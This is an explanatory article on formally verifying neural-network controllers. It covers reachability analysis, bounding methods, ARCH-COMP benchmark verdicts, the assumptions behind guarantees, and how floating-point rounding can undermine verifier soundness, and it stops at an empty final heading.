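# Reporting Formal Verification Results for Learned Controllers

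## What is a learned controller, and how is one verified?

A learned controller is a neural network that chooses the control actions of a physical system, such as how hard a car brakes, how far a drone tilts, or when a spacecraft fires its thrusters. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. Another common method trains the network to imitate an existing controller. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces work on neural networks in control back to the 1960s and attributes the current revival to better hardware, open software, large datasets and deeper networks.

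Training gives no guarantee about the finished controller. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) add in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a bad action may cause harm only several steps later, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time. Simulation catches some of these failures, but each run covers only one of infinitely many starting states. Industry relies on such sampling because it scales to large systems, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), but it cannot provide a formal guarantee.

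Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a stated property holds in every case within a stated range. The proof is about equations that model the network, the machine and its surroundings, so whether the property holds in practice depends on how accurately those equations describe the real system.

### The cruise control benchmark

Researchers who build verification tools compare them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. In one of these problems, adaptive cruise control, a network sets the acceleration of a car (the "ego" car) that is following another car.

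The physical system under control, or the set of equations that stands for it in a proof, is the plant. Here it has three equations for each car. Write x for a car's position, v for its speed, a for its acceleration, c for the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and a prime for a rate of change over time:

x′ = v

v′ = a

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

Speed changes position, acceleration changes speed, and acceleration moves gradually towards the commanded value, less a small air-drag term that grows with the square of the speed. A command therefore takes effect with a lag. After a tenth of a second, the acceleration has moved about 18% of the way to its new value.

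The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the speed the driver has set (30), the desired time gap to the car ahead (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars, and their relative speed. Its single output is the ego car's command c. The network computes a new command every 0.1 seconds (the control period), and the car holds that command until the next one arrives. Engineers call this sample-and-hold or zero-order hold. The controller and plant act on each other over time and together form the closed loop. "Open loop" refers to the network alone, as a map from inputs to outputs.

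A claim about the closed loop also needs an initial set, a horizon and a specification. The initial set is the set of starting states that the result covers. In this benchmark, the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, the ego car starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and neither car is accelerating. The units are presumably metres and metres per second. The horizon is the length of time covered, here 5 seconds or 50 control periods. The specification is the formal statement of the property. Here, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed when the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2 from time zero.

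All four tools return "verified". CORA took 3.176 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.920, JuliaReach 0.492 and immrax 0.120, though immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

The scenario is mild, as a calculation from its equations shows. The gap starts at no less than 79 metres, and the rule requires about 52. Over 5 seconds the lead car slows from 32 to roughly 23 metres per second. A controller that commanded zero acceleration throughout would also pass, with a gap of about 67 metres at the end, so the benchmark tests the verification tools far more than the controller.

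### From a starting set to a reachable set

The usual way to prove such a claim is reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set, meaning all the states that the modelled system can enter from the initial set within the horizon. Everett writes this as a recursion in which the set at step zero is the initial set, and each later set contains the states that the closed loop can reach in one step from the previous set.

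For the cruise control benchmark, the tool begins with a box of network inputs in which the distance lies between 79 and 100, the ego speed between 30 and 30.2, and the relative speed between 1.8 and 2.2, while the other two inputs are fixed. It then computes an interval that is certain to contain every command the network could issue for inputs in that box. Suppose this interval runs from −1 to 1. The plant equations turn it into a set of next states. Ignoring drag, the ego car's acceleration after 0.1 seconds lies between −0.18 and 0.18, its speed between about 29.99 and 30.21, and the distance between about 79.2 and 100.2. The tool must also cover every moment within the 0.1 seconds, because a car that comes too close partway through breaks the rule even if it recovers by the end.

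The tool starts the next control period from this new set and repeats the two steps until it has covered all 50 periods. It then checks whether any of the sets it has computed overlaps the unsafe set, which here contains the states where the distance is less than 10 + 1.4 times the ego speed. If none does, no modelled trajectory from the initial set breaks the rule within 5 seconds. Some benchmarks also require the system to reach a goal region, in which case the final set must lie wholly inside that region.

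Tools can seldom compute these sets exactly. Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching), so no algorithm can decide every case. The tools instead compute a larger set that contains the true one. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true set. But an overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the true set may still avoid them.

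The surplus also grows with each step, because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the last. Everett compares several methods on a simple moving mass controlled by a network with ten hidden neurons. The error is measured as how far the area of the computed set exceeds that of the smallest box around sampled states. A method that first bounded the network's commands and then applied the extremes to every state had an error of 654,556. A method that analysed network and plant together, and also cut the initial set into 16 pieces, had an error of 34 and took about a quarter of a second. The first method ignores how the command depends on the state. In the cruise controller, for example, it pairs the shortest distance with the strongest acceleration, which a well-designed network would never command. Much of the design of a modern tool goes into shapes and formulas that preserve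 this dependence. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error bound attached.

### Bounding a network by hand

The step that involves the network is small enough to carry out on paper for a toy case. Many networks build their outputs from the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such neurons,

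y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

with x anywhere between −1 and 1. The two terms add up to the absolute value of x, so y really ranges over [0, 1]. Suppose that the property to be proved is "y is at most 1.5", which is true.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, handles each neuron separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. That interval contains every possible output, but it also contains values above 1.5, so the method cannot confirm the property. It has not found an input that violates the property either, so the result is "unknown". The interval is too wide because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from both equaling 1.

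Splitting the input at 0 fixes this. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron lies in [0, 1] and the second is always 0, so y again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves satisfy the property and together cover the whole input range, so the verdict becomes "holds".

A better bounding method can sometimes avoid the split. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above it and one below, and carries these lines back through the network to the input. Over [−1, 1], the upper line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + 0.5, and the upper line for ReLU(−x) is −0.5x + 0.5. Because the lines keep the dependence on x that the intervals lost, the x terms cancel when the two are added, leaving y ≤ 1.

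On larger networks the straight lines also fit loosely, so verifiers return to splitting. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a verifier that keeps dividing whatever remains undecided until it has certified every part or found a real counterexample. The verifier can split an input's range or fix whether a given neuron is active. Everett warns that halving every dimension of an n-dimensional input already yields 2ⁿ pieces.

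A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property, and complete if it returns "holds" for every true one. A single pass of interval arithmetic is sound because its intervals include every possible value, but it is incomplete because it failed to confirm a true property in the toy case. The third verdict, "violated", needs a witness. For example, x = 1 shows that the property "y is at most 0.9" is false. Sasaki and colleagues call the same three outcomes "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

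The software that Li and colleagues describe tries the least computationally demanding methods first. It searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds in a single pass, and begins splitting only if both attempts fail. Splitting has a time limit, and if time runs out the software returns "unknown", even though the algorithm is complete in principle. For closed loops, when one of CORA's random simulations appears to violate the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis before returning "falsified", because an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

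An "unknown" result leaves open whether the system is safe. On one of the double pendulum problems in ARCH-COMP, CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds, but two other tools verified the property. CROWN-Reach split the same initial set into 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took about 14 minutes.

The word "complete" is confusing here because people also use it for a proof with nothing missing. "Gap-free" is a safer term for a proof in which every step from the stated assumptions to the conclusion is justified. Completeness is a property of an algorithm across all the questions it might be given, so an incomplete verifier can still produce a gap-free proof of a particular claim. For example, one pass of interval arithmetic put y in [0, 2], which proves that y is at most 2.5. An argument that uses a complete verifier can also have a gap. If someone runs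 one on a network together with plant equations estimated from a few test drives, and then concludes that the car is safe, the argument has a gap at the estimate that no property of the verifier can close. Claims of completeness for closed loops also need qualification because the general problem is undecidable. Kresse and colleagues, for instance, prove their procedure complete only relative to the enlarged sets it computes, and only when its search is exhaustive.

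### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The other main approach is to look for a single function of the state whose behaviour implies the property, which avoids step-by-step propagation. A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles. Like a measure of energy, V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. If a system halves its state x at every step, V = x² qualifies because each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value. A barrier function shows that a system never enters an unsafe region. In the form that Li and colleagues use, a function h is non-negative on the safe states, and its rate of change must be at least −αh for some positive constant α. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a trajectory that starts in the safe region stays there.

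Both kinds of function support claims without a time limit, which reachability analysis can do only when the set at one step fits inside the set at the step before. But someone has to find the function, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method is mostly limited to proving that a system settles or stays within bounds. Researchers now often train a second neural network to serve as V or h. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so the candidate may fail between them, and it counts as a certificate only once a verifier has checked it over the whole region. The verifier again has to determine whether an expression keeps its sign over a box of states, so the bounding and splitting from the toy case apply directly.

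### What tools can handle in 2026

Closed-loop verification still deals with small networks. Sasaki and colleagues state that no controller in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, or 12 inputs. Most of the plants, like that of the hundred-neuron cruise controller, are textbook systems such as pendulums and simplified vehicles. Even so, several problems are still hard for the tools. On the quadrotor, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each interval of the initial set to a hundredth of its original width. No tool has yet verified the spacecraft docking problem as posed. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts barely changed. The main advance was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

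Tools that verify networks in isolation have their own competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These tools can handle much larger networks than closed-loop tools can, because they run bound propagation and splitting in parallel on graphics processors and don't have to track a plant's state over time.

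*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply that machinery to the closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, represents all the time steps as one large graph that contains both the network's neurons and bounds on the plant's equations. It can split either kind of element, including the state at an intermediate time, which is not possible when analyzing the network alone. On 12 instances from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps, CLIPPER solved all but the quadrotor and the docking problem. CORA, the next best tool, solved 8. Six of CLIPPER's 10 solved instances were proofs that the property holds. In the other four, the property is false, and "solved" means that the tool computed the reachable set. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control, compared with 10 for immrax and 60 for CORA on the same discrete version.

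Other recent work expands the uses of a verifier more than the size of network it accepts. The FABRIC strategy combines the forward computation with a backward one, which starts from a target set and computes which states lead into it. When verification fails, ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed reachability analysis to find where the controller should have acted differently, changes its action only in those regions of the state space, and verifies the result again. It repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and a simple car, though only controllers that assign one fixed action to each of finitely many cells.

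Manganaris and colleagues report that set-based reachability has mostly been demonstrated on small simulated systems, and that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks. State-of-the-art robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, and work on verifying these with reachability analysis has only begun.

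## What does the verdict "verified" claim?

When a tool returns "verified" for the cruise controller, it has proved something about a set of equations and a network of a hundred neurons. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formula for the step from such a proof to a real machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model has the property and the assumptions are true, then the real system has the property.

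### The three parts of a guarantee

Ĝ is the model-level guarantee. It concerns only the model m and the materials x that engineers had at design time, such as training data, calibration logs and the trained network itself. A computer can therefore settle it without a real car. For the cruise controller, Ĝ is the statement that the modelled gap obeys the distance rule for 5 seconds from every state in the initial set.

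G is the real-world guarantee that an actual system w has the same property in the conditions e that it meets in operation. G has to be falsifiable, for example by someone measuring the gap on a road and finding it too small.

A is the assumption. It may refer to w, e, m and x together, written u, because it compares the model with the world. The cruise control proof assumes that the real car responds to commands at the modelled rate, that its sensors report the true distance and speeds, that the controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds, and that the lead car brakes as the benchmark prescribes. If any of these is false, the step to G fails. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin also require that an assumption could be true and could be false. This excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which nobody could check.

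If an assumption is false, the theorem about the model remains true, but it no longer implies anything about the real system. Suppose the lead car brakes with a command of −8 instead of −2. By the benchmark's equations, it stops after about 4.5 seconds. An ego car that held its speed would be about 7 to 30 metres behind it at the end of the 5 seconds, depending on their starting positions, but the rule requires 52 metres. An ego car that braked equally hard would keep the rule throughout. The network's behaviour would depend on its commands in states that the proof does not cover. The false assumption removes a reason to believe that the car is safe, but showing that the car is unsafe would require other evidence, such as a road test or a counterexample.

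An assumption must hold for the proof to apply to the car, but if it is false, the car may well be safe for reasons that the proof does not capture. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin's definition can mislead here because they call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee. Read literally, this means that a false assumption would make the guarantee false, which their formula does not imply.

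Engineers have some choice between modeling many possibilities for a condition, so that the proof covers them all, and modeling one possibility and assuming that the world will match it. The verdict is "verified" either way, but the second approach relies on a much stronger assumption. Results from the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition show how much depends on this choice.

### The pilot in VerticalCAS

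VerticalCAS is a benchmark set of nine neural networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot's aircraft is called the "ownship" and the other is the "intruder". Every second the system issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The previous advisory determines which network the system uses, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The network's inputs are the altitude difference, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

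The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The benchmark has four cases, with initial climb rates of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5 feet per second. The rule is that the altitude difference must exceed 100 feet after each of the next ten one-second steps. (Even the units need care. Sasaki and colleagues print the advisories in feet per second, which would have the aircraft climbing faster than sound. The code in JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)* treats them as feet per minute.)

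In the model, the pilot can choose from up to three accelerations for each advisory. For "do not descend" they are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3 upwards, where g is gravitational acceleration, 32.2 feet per second squared. The specification requires the rule to hold "for all possible choices of acceleration by the pilot". With three options at each of ten steps, there are up to 59,049 sequences of choices. Some tools cannot handle these efficiently, so the organisers allow a tool to assume instead that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer together.

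CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both substitutes, while JuliaReach analysed only the middle one. The tools' results agree wherever they analysed the same substitute. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson and colleagues, 2020) records that an older tool, VenMAS, had already covered every pilot choice for the same initial states.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration, 2026 | Worst acceleration, 2026 | Every pilot choice, VenMAS 2020 |
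|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | violated | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated | violated |

The networks, the starting states and the rule are the same in every column. At −22.5 only the pilot differs, and the margin is narrow. Johnson and colleagues give a counterexample from VenMAS in which the altitude difference goes from 129 feet to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7. These numbers match a pilot who accelerates upwards at g/4, the gentlest response that the model allows. With 7g/24, which is about 1.3 feet per second squared more, the same equations give 129, 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet, and the rule holds.

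Both verdicts at −22.5 are correct, because each is a theorem about a different model. The "verified" result applies to a flight only if the pilot always responds with exactly the middle acceleration, which no real pilot does. Under the specification as written, −22.5 fails and only −19.5 passes.

A result for the worst acceleration is more useful, but it does not necessarily cover every choice either, because that strategy picks the worst option at each step separately. A pilot who chose differently would reach a different altitude, where the networks might issue a different advisory, and the outcome several steps later could be worse. For −19.5, VenMAS covers every choice by checking all the sequences.

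Some assumptions about the pilot remain even then. In the original model, from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), the pilot may choose any acceleration in an interval, such as g/4 to g/3, whereas the benchmark allows only three values. Both models assume that the pilot complies at once. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a human pilot may respond late, or may be accelerating in the wrong direction when the advisory arrives.

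The best result in the table, the proof for a climb rate of −19.5, covers only pilots who respond immediately. If the pilot responds a second late, the rule can fail. Suppose that the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder at that climb rate and the pilot continues the descent unchanged for the first second. The altitude difference falls to 109.5 feet. Even if the pilot then applies g/3, the strongest acceleration in the model, the difference is 95.4 feet a second later, so the rule fails whatever the networks advise.

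### When the controller acts

The single pendulum benchmark shows a similar dependence on timing. A network applies a torque to an upside-down pendulum, which starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The property requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The network updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify the property under these conditions.

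The fourth tool, immrax, treats this network, too, as acting continuously, which makes the property false. Sasaki and colleagues describe a simulation in which the pendulum starts from the upper corner of the initial set and has not entered the permitted range after half a second.

Most real controllers run on digital hardware and update at intervals, so the sampled model is usually the closer one. But its proof assumes an update every 0.05 seconds, and the property may not hold on a faster processor. Although faster updates usually improve control, the property fails in the continuous model. It stops holding somewhere between an update every 0.05 seconds and no interval at all, and neither proof shows where.

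The failure may be slight. In 2020, VenMAS analysed a version of the pendulum that moves in discrete steps and starts from angles up to 1.2. According to Johnson and colleagues, it found a violation at step 10, the half-second mark, and proved that the pendulum stays within the permitted range from step 11 to step 20, so the pendulum was late by one control period. Johnson and colleagues also warn that turning continuous equations into discrete ones creates a different system, so results for the two are not directly comparable. The pendulum therefore has at least three timing models, and a verdict for one does not apply to the others without an argument.

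Timing also affects whether a tool can reach a verdict. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, explain that a higher control frequency tends to shrink the region that existing methods can prove safe. More updates mean more analysis steps over the same period, and each step adds approximation error. A proof that fails for this reason comes from a limit of the analysis, whereas in the pendulum result a simulated trajectory breaks the rule.

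### An inconsistent entry for attitude control

Sasaki and colleagues report inconsistent results for the attitude control benchmark, which may be a second example of the effect of timing. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons applies torques to a rotating rigid body, and the state must stay out of an unsafe box for 3 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify this with an update every 0.1 seconds. For immrax, Sasaki and colleagues put a cross in their results table, meaning "falsified", but write in the paragraph on the same result that immrax was able to verify the benchmark. In their closing discussion, they list attitude control among the cases where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which agrees with the table.

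The disagreement predates the 2026 round. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, include the same cross and the same sentence about successful verification. In their discussion, they also state that immrax found counterexamples for both the pendulum and attitude control.

Two of the three passages in each report therefore favour "falsified", but only the account of the pendulum describes a trajectory that breaks the rule. The benchmark's definition may have contributed to the confusion, because it specifies that the system should not reach the unsafe box and then adds, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." On that wording, a tool's developers could succeed at the stated task and still record a cross. The pendulum is much better evidence that timing changes verdicts than attitude control, which will remain weak evidence until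 someone reruns the analysis or publishes the violating trajectory.

### Where the system starts

A proof for an initial set also holds for every subset of it, and a violation found in one set is also a violation for any larger set that contains it. Shrinking the initial set can therefore change the verdict from "violated" or "unknown" to "verified", but the new verdict covers fewer initial states.

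*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2023) reports that CORA found a violation for the pendulum with initial angles from 1.0 to 1.2 radians. In 2026, the initial angles run from 1.0 to 1.175 radians, and CORA verifies the property. The upper limits differ by 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees. Someone who compared only the two result tables might conclude that the controller or the tool had improved.

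Changing the specification can have the same effect. In 2023, CORA also found violations for both double pendulum controllers. The specification for the controller that the organisers call "less robust" required all four state variables to stay between −1 and 1.7. The 2026 specification allows −1.7 to 2, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify that the controller meets it.

CORA's result for CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, needs similar care. The specification requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds after the start. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to follow 500 updates, ten times as many as in cruise control. CORA's table has a tick for this problem, with an asterisk beside the name. According to the text, the tick applies to a smaller initial set, in which each radius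 is 40% of the original. The cart's starting position, for example, lies within 0.04 of the centre instead of 0.1. The set has four dimensions, so CORA's proof covers only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume and leaves the rest unverified.

JuliaReach's table, by contrast, has a question mark for the quadrotor. The benchmark allows each of the drone's three position coordinates and three velocity components to start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach's proof covers intervals a hundredth as wide in all six dimensions, which is a trillionth of that volume. The table also has a question mark for spacecraft docking, although JuliaReach proved that property for starting velocities up to half the required size, which is a quarter of the original volume. The same competition report therefore shows a proof for 2.6% of the initial set as a tick and a proof for 25% as a question mark.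 Both conventions are defensible, and the text explains each case, but a reader who counts ticks would get the wrong impression.

Even the full quadrotor set varies only six of the model's 12 state variables. The benchmark fixes the other six (the three angles that describe the drone's tilt and heading, and their rates of change) at exactly zero. CORA's and CROWN-Reach's proofs for the full set therefore cover only a drone that starts perfectly level and without any rotation, a condition that no drone in the air meets exactly. Judging by how such systems behave, the controller very probably copes with a slight tilt too, but the proofs do not cover that case.

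### What "violated" and "unknown" mean for the real system

A "violated" verdict, with its witness trajectory, also depends on an assumption to apply to the real system. A proof of safety carries over only if the model includes everything relevant that the real system can do, while a violation carries over only if the real system can do what the witness describes. Modelling a very wide range of behaviour, such as an extremely erratic pilot, therefore makes a proof of safety easier to transfer and a violation harder. The VerticalCAS witness at −22.5 is believable in this respect because it requires only a pilot who complies promptly but gently.

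The witness still does not describe a near mid-air collision, which the benchmark defines as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. The benchmark's formula tests only the vertical distance. The encounter begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, and the witness violates the formula after 3 seconds. In the VenMAS analysis, the altitude difference is back above 100 feet at every later step. The "verified" results share this limit, since a proof for −19.5 covers only ten steps and ends 15 seconds before the aircraft could collide.

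A violation may also be unavoidable with any controller. At −28.5, even if the aircraft starts in the most favourable position, 133 feet above the intruder, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 from the first instant, the altitude difference after two seconds is only 97.5 feet. No advisory in the model permits a stronger acceleration, so no controller could keep the rule from this initial set. At −25.5, the same is true for the closest starting positions. Readers can therefore learn about the choice of initial states from these two rows of the table, but almost nothing about the quality of the networks.

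A verdict of "violated" means that at least one trajectory breaks the property, but it does not indicate how often the system fails. CROWN-Reach disproved the property for the "more robust" double pendulum controller by simulating from one corner of the initial set, where both angles and both angular velocities take their largest allowed value of 1.3. JuliaReach used the same corner. Determining whether failures are common across the rest of the set requires sampling or a probabilistic analysis.

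Sometimes the verdict itself is doubtful. In the 2020 competition, the tool NNV reported that VerticalCAS was unsafe at all four climb rates, under both the middle-acceleration and worst-acceleration strategies. But VenMAS proved in the same round that a climb rate of −19.5 is safe for every pilot choice, and in 2025 NNV verified that rate under both strategies. Perhaps in 2020 only NNV's enlarged reachable sets for that rate, and no actual trajectories, entered the unsafe zone, which would justify no more than "unknown". Readers should look for a concrete trajectory before accepting "violated".

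An "unknown" result does not settle whether the system is safe. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor, for example, but two other tools could. The navigation benchmark shows that the way a network is trained can make it harder to verify. A simulated robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 seconds, and the organisers supply two networks of the same size for the task. They trained the first on individual states and the second on whole sets of states. CORA proved that both networks satisfy the specification, taking 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

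No such second check exists for spacecraft docking. CORA's simulations appear stable, but its computed reachable set grows so fast that it becomes useless, and JuliaReach's proof only goes up to half the starting velocity. The simulations are some evidence that the controller works, but the property could still fail from an initial state that nobody has simulated.

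## Does the proof cover the program that runs?

Every verdict so far concerns a network as a mathematical function, with real-number weights and exact arithmetic. The controller in a car is a program that stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so its output usually differs slightly from the function's. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat the function and the program as different mathematical objects and show that a correct proof about one can fail for the other. They note that Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) call the difference the "implementation gap".

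Applying a model-level guarantee to a real car therefore also requires assuming that the program behaves enough like the function for the property to still hold. The verifier is a program too, and if it contains a bug, the guarantee may be false even for the model.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually approximate real numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation: a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of two. Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53 significant binary digits, and single precision (32 bits) keeps 24. Just above 2⁵³, double precision can represent only every second whole number. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two of them, and under the usual rule the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

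(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. The number format also matters, because (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Each neuron adds up weighted inputs, so its output can depend on the order of addition, which programmers seldom control. According to Szász and colleagues, the order depends on the hardware, memory size, software libraries and even batch size, the number of inputs the program processes at once. When a processor adds numbers in parallel, the order may change from one run to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs.

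An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), showed that rounding can falsify a verifier's result for an ordinary network. Jia and Rinard trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs and did not modify the networks afterward. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to establish that no change within a small permitted range would alter the network's label for a given image. For each of five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library, they found verified images that received a different label after a change within that range.

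The images were far from typical because Jia and Rinard searched for cases where the verified claim held by a margin of almost zero, so that rounding could change the result. They also prove that such cases exist for practically every classifier. If a continuous network classifies some input robustly and does not give all inputs the same label, the margin must take every small positive value somewhere between the robust inputs and the others. Better training can change which inputs have these small margins, but it cannot eliminate them.

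### What interval methods guarantee

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding outwards (each lower bound down and each upper bound up).

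The sum above shows why outward rounding may not be enough. Suppose a verifier evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Both steps are exact, so it returns the interval [1, 1], which contains the true value. But a program that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier follows the program's order, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 outwards to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains both the program's output and the true value.

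Szász and colleagues prove both observations in general. An interval computed with any order of operations contains the exact result. It also contains the program's result if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows that order in the same number format. But if the program might use any order, there are always some inputs and some verifier order for which the interval misses a possible output. This holds for every fixed rounding rule in the standard floating-point format.

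To be safe, the verifier would have to follow the orders of addition that produce the lowest and highest outputs. Obvious orders, such as largest to smallest, do not always produce the lowest output. Szász and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that finding the right order is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists for large sums.

Their proofs use plain sums of constants. Networks contain such sums, so the problem affects them too. It also affects more refined methods, because on a sum of constants the straight-line bounds in the CROWN family of verifiers reduce to interval arithmetic, and zonotope methods give somewhat wider intervals with the same weakness.

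### A test of ten verifier configurations

To test verifiers in practice, Szász and colleagues made five versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten.

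Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of these images, because in some possible environment the network gives a different label. Of the three versions that depended on the order of operations, all ten configurations met this standard on the easiest, four on the middle one, and none on the hardest. None met it on the version that depended on the number format. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes to luck, since nothing in the theory guarantees them, and conclude that none of the ten configurations is practically sound.

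The result is weaker for the hardest order-dependent version, which scored 98.11% in all eight environments tested, so the verifiers missed a possible failure that nobody had observed. The failure that depends on the number format did occur, and every configuration missed it. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network that passes verification and then misbehaves on the customer's hardware. The experiment does not measure how often an honestly trained network would do so.

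### Making the deployment environment part of the claim

The direct remedy is to fix the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations, and to have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. However, the proof then covers only one build on one type of processor. A new library version, compiler setting or chip may change the order of additions, and someone must then repeat the proof or show that the change is harmless. Fixing the order also sacrifices some of the speed of parallel hardware. This hardly matters for a controller of a hundred neurons, which one processor core can evaluate well within a tenth of a second, but it could matter for a network that reads camera images.

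Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. The program stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1024. Adding these numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total overflows, meaning it grows too large to store. The remaining rounding errors have known limits. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers throughout. But rounding the weights to the new format creates a different network, so engineers have to verify the converted network and include in their claim that no number overflows.

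Another option is to widen every neuron's interval enough to cover the rounding error. A textbook bound covers ordinary addition in any order. For n terms whose absolute values add up to S, the error is at most roughly (n − 1) × u × S, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (2⁻⁵³ in double precision). In the example with 2⁵³, the error is at most about 4, so the result lies between −3 and 5, which includes the troublesome 0. This method makes the bounds looser and still assumes a number format and ordinary summation. Some fast convolution algorithms rearrange the calculation more drastically, and Jia and Rinard consider it an open question how well error bounds would work for them.

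All three remedies make an unstated assumption explicit. That assumption is also among the easier ones to check, because engineers can inspect the program and the processor, but they can't know in advance how hard the car ahead will brake.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

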